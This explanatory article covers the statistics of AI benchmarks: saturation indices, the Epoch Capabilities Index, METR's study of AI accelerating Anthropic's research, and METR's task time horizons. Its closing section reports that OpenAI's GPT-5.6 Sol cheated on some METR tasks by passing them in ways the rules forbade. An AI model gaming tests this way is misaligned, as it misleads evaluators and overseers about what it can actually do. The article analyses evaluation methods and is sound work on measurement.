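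Very small tests need a different formula. For the model that answered 28 of 30 AIME questions correctly, the simple formula gives a 95% range of 84% to 102%, but a score can't exceed 100%. A method suited to small samples gives about 79% to 98%. The choice of method can also decide whether a difference counts as significant. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems to which OpenAI had access, and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. This 30-point gap is significant under the simple formula, which requires about 27 points. But an exact test shows that if the model were equally likely to solve problems in either set, a gap at least this unlikely would occur about 7% of the time, which agrees with Epoch AI's judgment that the difference is not significant.

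The highest score in a ranking is also likely to be inflated by chance. If ten equally capable models take a test and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points above the models' true level. Newspapers report that score as a record, but retesting the same model will usually give a lower one.

### Measuring saturation

As the best models approach the maximum score, the gaps between them shrink. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score, and stagnated when they are indistinguishable but far from that score. On a stagnated benchmark, scores may separate again as models improve.

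Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the difference

S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of at least 0.7 as high saturation and one of at least 0.9 as very high.

Unusually, they put the square root of the number of questions, n, into the formula for the standard error, instead of n itself. The benchmarks in their sample range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using n itself would give the largest ones such small standard errors that they would almost never count as saturated.

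Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 93%. If we calculate the standard error of the difference using the square root of 500, about 22.4, as the number of questions, we get 7.1 points. R, the difference divided by its standard error, is then 0.28, and S, the measure of saturation, is 0.92, which counts as very high. Using all 500 questions with the same scores gives a standard error of 1.5 points, an R of 1.33 and an S of 0.17, which counts as low.

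More extreme cases show where the index goes wrong:

| Test | Best and fifth-best score | Questions | S with the square root | S with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% and 93% | 500 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| A much larger test | 95% and 93% | 10,000 | 0.70 | below 0.001 |
| A very hard test | 3% and 0% | 68 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

On the test with 10,000 questions, the two models are about six standard errors apart by the ordinary formula. The benchmark separates them easily, but it still counts as highly saturated on the index. Using all the questions can cause the opposite error. In the first row, S is 0.17, which suggests that the benchmark works well, but the gap of 1.33 standard errors is too small to rule out chance. S would have to fall to about 0.02 to meet the usual 95% standard.

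The third row resembles FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark Epoch AI announced in September 2026, in which a model must prove or disprove 68 conjectures that mathematicians had not resolved. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%. Even if the fifth system solved nothing, S would be 0.78. The index can be equally high for a test that nearly every leading model passes and one that nearly every leading model fails, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that high values can occur at low scores and describe such cases as stagnation.

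### What 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 in the top band. That count depends on the choice of the square root, because using the full number of questions instead would lower S for every benchmark with a gap between the first and fifth models. When they made that change, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although most of the others moved only to a neighbouring one. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are highly saturated.

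In a model that considered several properties together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The evidence on age is weaker than this suggests, because the trend across age groups was not statistically significant (42.9% of benchmarks released within the previous two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old). Age could plausibly matter, since developers have had longer to train for older tests and models have improved. The link with number of questions is partly built into the index, because a test with more questions has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower S for the same gap in scores.

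The study found no sign that keeping a test private delays saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private tests saturated half as often as public ones, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so a sample this small can easily hide a large benefit. Privacy is unlikely to prevent saturation altogether, since a model that has truly become better at mathematics will also do better on a private mathematics test.

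Akhtar and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks written by experts last longer than those written by online workers. The crowd-written benchmarks are older, so age may explain at least part of the difference. The comparison is somewhat better among tests of similar age, where they name ARC-AGI as an expert-written series that remained unsaturated. But their data end in late 2025, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had passed 90% by July 2026.

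### A mastered task or a blunt instrument

When the top scores on a benchmark are close together, the models may have mastered the task, or the benchmark may be unable to measure the remaining differences between them. Mastery is good news for a developer who wants to know whether a model is ready for school-level mathematics, but in either case the scores are little help to someone choosing between two models.

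The level of the scores helps to separate the possibilities. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a range of five questions. It is reasonable to conclude that they had mastered this kind of problem, provided they had not seen the answers, but Akhtar and colleagues record contamination as a known problem for this benchmark. On LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to limit contamination, the leaders scored around 79% and were about one point apart. They had clearly not mastered it, but they might all have lacked the same ability, or the remaining questions might have been faulty, as many were on SWE-bench Verified.

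The failures are more informative than the index. If every model fails the same questions, experts can check whether those questions are faulty or simply very hard. If each model fails different questions from one attempt to the next, the remaining errors reflect unreliability, which may still matter to users. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes, even though it looks trivial on a chart. For a bank that processes a million forms, that would mean 10,000 fewer forms with mistakes.

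The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement gives Astra's score as 98% in the text and 97.6% in a table, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes. The corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public, and the main score uses only the private ones, according to systems-analysis.ru. Both figures are therefore roundings of 40 problems out of 41. QbitAI reports that Astra afterwards solved the last problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

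The rise is far larger than sampling error, but the first and last scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, 19 of which later turned out to contain errors. Even if all 19 were unsolvable, a score of 5% on the whole set would mean only about 8% on the sound problems, so the corrections explain very little of the rise. Differences in harness and number of attempts might explain a little more, though hardly 90 points.

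Astra can produce the right answers to nearly all of the Tier 4 problems. Tier 4 can no longer show whether a later model is better, because only one private problem, worth 2.4 points, was left unsolved. There is still mathematics that Astra can't do, since it scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the new benchmark as a more rigorous way to track progress on open problems, and every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem. The two scores measure different things, because Tier 4 asks for answers that mathematicians already know, while the Erdős problems require a new proof that a computer can check.

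Benchmark makers can also restore a test's ability to distinguish between leading models by removing the questions those models always solve, as Artificial Analysis did with CritPt v2. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40 remaining questions. If it solved all 30 of the removed questions, it would score 84% on the full set. The revision of the whole index also widened the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at low and maximum effort from 20 points to 29.

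The drawback is that the new scores don't continue the old series. A reader who compared Astra's 84% on the full CritPt set with its 72% on the hard subset would conclude that it had become worse at physics. A future model that scored 80% on the hard subset would be an improvement on Astra, even though 80 is less than 84. Epoch AI handles such a revision by listing the old and new versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks in its capabilities index. To compare scores across versions, testers need results from models tested on both, or a method that estimates each test's difficulty from many models' results. Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

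## Combining benchmarks into one index and reading its rate of change

FrontierMath Tier 4 was useful for tracking progress for only 14 months, from its launch to GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Scores on a single benchmark usually start near zero, climb, then flatten near the top. The flat parts reflect the limits of the test, so only the climb in the middle is much use for judging how fast models are improving.

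These short trends can't simply be joined into a long one, because each benchmark measures something different. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from before the era of chatbots. Someone with a chart of speech recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. To join two benchmarks, a researcher has to know how much harder one is than the other, and can learn this from the scores of models tested on both.

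### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Psychologists and exam boards have a similar problem when different pupils sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory, is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Ho and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in December 2025, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on their model:

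expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Each AI model has one capability value. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that point.

Consider an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1:

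| Capability of the model | Slope × (capability − difficulty) | Expected score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 165 | 1.5 | 82% | 32 points |
| 180 | 3 | 95% | 13 points |

Equal steps of 15 in capability produce very unequal gains in score. The gains shrink by more than half because the benchmark has run out of hard questions, so someone who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed by that much.

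The same formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose benchmark A is easy, benchmark B is hard, and both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on A, so its capability equals A's difficulty. A newer model scores 95% on A and 18% on B, which puts its capability 30 points above A's difficulty and 15 points below B's, so B is 45 points harder than A. If the latest model scores 82% on B, its capability is 15 points above B's difficulty and therefore 60 points above the old model's capability.

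A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models score low on it. A model counts as capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks. Difficulty and capability depend on each other, as in a set of simultaneous equations, and there is a solution as long as enough models and benchmarks overlap. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks. It looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used.

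The link between two benchmarks is least reliable when one of them is nearly saturated. If the newer model in the example had scored 97% on A instead of 95%, the estimated gap between the two benchmarks would have grown by about 5 index points. That is more than four months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and the two-point difference in score could easily be luck. Around the middle of the scale, the same difference moves the estimate by less than one index point.

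Faulty questions cause a similar problem, because the formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100%. A perfect programmer who failed all the faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified would score 83.6%. With a slope of 0.1, that score alone would put the programmer only 16 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Results from other benchmarks can partly correct this estimate.

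### What an index point means

The index has no natural unit or zero point. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every slope, would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI chose the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 174 is therefore not 16% more capable than one at 150, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as warm as one at 10°C.

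Differences between scores are more meaningful, but they depend on the formula. Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, a claim that follows from its choice of a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve might fit the same results about as well and stretch some parts of the scale more than others. That would hardly change the ranking of models, but it might change their measured rate of progress.

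The index can also rise steadily while another measure of progress accelerates. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship held, a constant gain of 14 points a year would mean that the length of task a model can complete doubled about every four months. Whether progress looks "steady" or "exponential" therefore depends partly on the scale used.

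Capability may also have more than one dimension. A model that excels at mathematics and struggles with law may get the same index score as one with the opposite strengths. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, which summarises performance across many tasks, and acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A single score also may not show when progress shifts from some abilities to others.

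The choice of tests can change which of two models an index ranks higher. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index puts Claude Opus 5.5 one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but Bogaart and colleagues report that, on the ECI, Astra has a 72% probability of being the more capable of the two. Epoch AI can calculate such probabilities because it recently adopted a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. The 72% figure accounts for uncertainty about the scores, but not for doubts about whether these are the right benchmarks.

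Artificial Analysis publishes its Intelligence Index for comparing current models. On 27 October 2026, it launched a separate Progress Index for measuring the pace of improvement.

### Separating ability from model size

A statistical model can find one number that explains most benchmark results without showing what that number represents. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that it often represents little more than the AI model's size, or its number of parameters. Larger language models tend to do better on almost every test, so a method that looks for what the scores have in common will mostly measure size.

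Kearns compares two existing approaches. Social scientists use latent factor models, which explain test scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. These were designed for people, who have no parameter count, so they don't account for an AI model's size. Computer scientists use observational scaling laws, which compress many scores into a few numbers and use those to predict results on other tasks. Kearns objects that this approach ignores measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the particular benchmarks used.

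Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two. It assumes that a model's size influences a set of hidden abilities, which in turn influence its scores, with an allowance for error in each score. If two models of equal size differ in how well they handle logic puzzles, an index dominated by size would place them close together, whereas Kearns's method can attribute the difference to a specific ability.

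Kearns fitted all three methods to OpenLLM Leaderboard results on subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks. His structured model described the data more economically than the latent factor model, and the dominant factor that had stood in for model size disappeared. A method with enough adjustable parts can describe almost any set of scores it has already seen, so it also matters how well it predicts new ones. To test this, Kearns withheld some subtasks, estimated the models' abilities from the rest and predicted their scores on the withheld ones. The structured model's predictions were more accurate than those of the observational scaling laws.

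The withheld subtasks came from the same collection as the others, so the test shows less about how well the method would predict results on a new kind of work. The method also requires each model's size, which the leading companies generally keep secret, so Epoch AI could not simply adopt it for frontier models. Its main lesson for the ECI is that a higher score is evidence that a model does better across many tests, but doesn't show whether the developer found a way to improve reasoning or built a larger model of the same kind.

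### The series since 2023

The following table shows some milestone models in the index. Small differences between their values are unreliable because the values come from different editions of the index, which Epoch AI refits in full as new results arrive.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
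| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models and a shift towards reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct solutions.

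Both measures show the acceleration, so an oddity in one of them is less likely to have produced it. However, both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so they are not fully independent. If developers began to train mainly on such tasks in 2024, both measures would have risen faster even if other abilities had not.

A speed-up can also take several forms. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares seven possible shapes on four measures of capability. The shapes include a straight line, two straight lines with a break between them, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and curves that steepen continuously. Progress stays at a higher speed after a single break but keeps getting faster on an exponential curve. These two patterns can look alike for a year or two after the change, especially when there are only a few record-setting models to compare.

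Fable 5.2's score is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. It is 20 points higher than that of Gemini 3 Pro, released almost exactly a year earlier, while the trend is 14 points a year. But Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4, so the year's gain could be from about 16 to 22 points, before allowing for uncertainty in Fable's score. Starting or ending a comparison at a record also tends to exaggerate the pace. Bogaart and colleagues say AI may be speeding up AI research, but call the score "just one data point".

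### METR's study of Anthropic

The public index covers only released models, but METR included unreleased ones when it studied whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

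#### The index and the estimates

METR's main published measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began including the AECI in its system cards, which describe its tests of new models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that the AECI follows Epoch AI's method but adds results from internal benchmarks. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI's data covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable.

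To measure a change in pace, Anthropic fits two connected straight lines to the scores and divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the acceleration is an illusion. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

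METR also considered evidence it could not publish when forming its overall judgment. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

#### The unreleased models

Three of the models in the analysis, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They strongly affect the result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR says its own figure is higher because it included new models not yet on sale, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Someone who looked only at released products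 would have seen the speed-up later and given a lower estimate of it.

Including the unreleased models also makes the result harder to check, and they may provide less independent evidence than three separate points on a chart suggest. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models. dprkay infers that each pair is the same underlying model at different stages of training. The unreleased versions differ from the public ones by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

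In dprkay's view, the data also fit another explanation: scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, which succeeded Opus as its largest family of models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. Anthropic's analysis in early 2026 put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, only about one point above it. Such a jump would be a real gain in capability, but it would not imply the same gain every year, and a trend line drawn through it would be too steep.

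#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but considers this figure very uncertain. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them and does not yet make the most important contributions on its own.

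In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual workers does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

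Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out why a large gain for individuals could be consistent with a mere doubling overall. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation starts from effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms:

1. Suppose computation and algorithms used to contribute equally to growth in effective compute. If overall growth doubles and the contribution from computation stays the same, the contribution from algorithms has to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because her assumptions are uncertain and AI may not explain the whole speed-up.
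2. Researchers need computers for experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple economic model where both inputs matter equally, tripling the output with the same computers takes nine times as much labour (3 squared), and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times.

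The result is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the agreement is only modest evidence that AI was the cause. The calculation assumes that AI roughly doubled the rate of progress, then works out how much help researchers would need. Different assumptions about experiments or easy ideas would give a very different answer.

#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, the redactions also cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He attributes them to commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers.

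Readers can therefore examine the AECI estimate, at least in outline, but have to trust METR on the cause. They have some reasons to do so. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though a company preparing to sell shares has an interest in appearing to progress quickly.

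The difference between "almost twice" and "twice" matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the increase. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

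In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An index with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't determine whether a company has passed a threshold of 2.

### Faster capability or a different mix of tests

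An index can rise faster because models are improving faster, because its benchmarks have changed, or because developers have started training more directly for the abilities it measures.

Anthropic used 11 evaluations in the AECI for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that the scores of all the models on the new chart shifted slightly. A change in the mix of tests can make the whole trend look steeper if it favours abilities that are improving quickly.

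A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose models steadily gain 20 points a year in programming and 8 in everything else. An index that weights the two equally would rise by 14 points a year. If its makers raised the weight of programming to three-quarters, it would rise by 17, an apparent acceleration of about 20%. Even an index consisting only of programming tests would rise just 1.4 times as fast as the original. To produce METR's figure of 1.9 this way, programming would have to gain about 27 points a year while everything else gained almost nothing. A change in the mix of tests could therefore explain part of the acceleration, but probably not all of it.

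Changes in training are a more serious rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments, the blogger nostalgebraist argued after METR's report appeared that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two, and the change is visible in the public ECI even without internal models. Few people credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have the same cause as OpenAI's, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, arriving a year later.

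This explanation fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, since companies that had already made the change would not speed up again. It also fits METR's warning that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with an extended reasoning mode, in February 2025, about eight months before its trend changed. The company may have expanded this kind of training only later, but outsiders do not know when. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI, but readers cannot examine its reasons.

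The acceleration may not extend to all AI capabilities, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and the AECI concentrates on such tasks. METR's executive summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives this focus as one reason METR may have overestimated the acceleration. It also gives reasons METR may have underestimated it, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen further and that the AECI has at times grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

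Anthropic could test the effect of the changing mix of benchmarks by giving the same private tasks to its models from 2024, 2025 and 2026, and publishing separate trends for tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need human judgment. If both trends steepened at the same time, a change in the tests or in training aims would be a much less likely explanation for the steepening.

Later scores should help distinguish a one-off change in training from AI speeding up its own development. After a one-off change, the AECI should keep rising in a roughly straight line, at about 29 points a year. If better models are speeding up the research that produces still better models, the line should keep getting steeper unless good ideas become harder to find at the same pace. Models 2 to 4 span only about four months, which is too short to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

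## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

A gain of 14 points on a capability index has no everyday meaning. METR's time horizon is easier to understand because it is measured in hours of skilled human work, but people often infer more from those hours than the method supports.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The calculation has five steps:

1. METR recruits software engineers to do each task and times them. There are about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so times of one, two and four hours give a task length of two hours.
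2. Each model attempts the same tasks with the same instructions, typically eight times per task according to METR (2026), and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a scale where each step up multiplies the time by the same factor. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

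METR combined three sets of tasks because no single set could suit both GPT-2, from 2019, and much later models. As Second Thoughts explains, the easiest set has 66 single steps of a programmer's work, each taking a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest set has problems on which most experts can make progress given a full eight hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the AI critic Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, writing code that processes payments arriving from different time zones in different currencies and avoids duplicates. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

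The curve in the third step has this formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR therefore assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. It makes no such assumption about growth over time, because it does not use release dates to fit the curves. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

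### Success at 50% and at 80%

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter because a model succeeds more often on shorter tasks. In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Newer models have since passed both figures.

The first figure is 10.7 times the second, a difference of about 3.4 doublings. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 3.4 gives a β of about 0.41, which means that the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles. The rest of the curve follows from this:

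| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so a model can still complete some tasks beyond its horizon. If β stays the same from one model to the next, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. With a doubling time of four months and a gap of 3.4 doublings, models reach a given task length at 80% success about 14 months after they reach it at 50%.

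Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar, since the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. The 80% horizon only partly answers him, because it is not measured separately from the 50% horizon. METR (2026) explains in a January note on the method's limits that a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If a new model solves more of the longest tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data with a different statistical model and concluded that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

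METR says that nobody can fit horizons for higher success rates without much larger and better benchmarks. The formula would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks of similar length, and its whole suite had 228 tasks of all lengths. Even with 300 tasks, a model with a 99% success rate would fail only about three, and a few faulty tasks could account for all of those failures.

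A user also can't count on a model with a 50% success rate to succeed after enough attempts, because its failures tend to concentrate on particular tasks. If a model's attempts at a task were independent, Nguyen and Fithian would expect all of them to have the same result in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. At its horizon, a model is closer to being able to do some tasks and unable to do others than to having an even chance on each.

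### What the hours do not measure

A time horizon of 12 hours refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. It does not mean that a model can work for 12 hours without help, because the calculation ignores how long the model takes. A model could finish such a task in a few minutes, or run for several days and achieve nothing.

METR's tasks differ from real work, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of a 40-hour-a-week job. The tasks come with written instructions and an automatic scorer, but an employee often has to find out what needs doing and persuade colleagues that it was done well. METR has listed several differences, including automatic scoring, which leaves less room for value judgments, and the absence of other agents to work or compete with. Transformer quotes this list in its criticism of the chart, along with two further differences: few tasks require the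 careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

Not all of these differences make the tasks easier for models than for people. An employee who already knows a project may need much less time than an outsider who has to learn it first, so a task that METR records as eight hours may take the employee less time. Researchers need data from work inside a company to learn how a horizon relates to that work. Naam uses such data to argue that the chart overstates what AI can do there.

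METR also warns against converting a horizon directly into time saved. Researchers would first have to estimate how long a task of a given length takes a person with the model's help, which requires much richer data, such as screen recordings or AI code editor logs. A programmer might save almost no time on a task that a model completes in half of its attempts, if checking the result takes as long as doing the work.

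### The shortage of long tasks

To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less. In version 1.1, published in January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. People had completed and timed only five of those 31. For the others, METR relied on estimates, which it uses for 29% of tasks overall.

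Measured times are scarce because they take so long to collect. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of a skilled engineer's time, about a month's work, for one point on the chart, and some of those attempts will fail.

The horizons of the best models are very uncertain because there are so few long tasks. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 in December 2025 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 could solve most of the long tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a member of METR's staff, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least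 some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

As models fail fewer tasks, estimates of their time horizons depend more on choices about the analysis. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR described values above 16 hours as unreliable with that task suite.

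#### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

The clearest example of this sensitivity is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR gave three values for its 50% horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ only in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by passing a task in a way the rules did not allow. Counting these attempts as failures lowers the fitted curve and gives the shortest horizon, while counting them as successes raises it and gives the longest.

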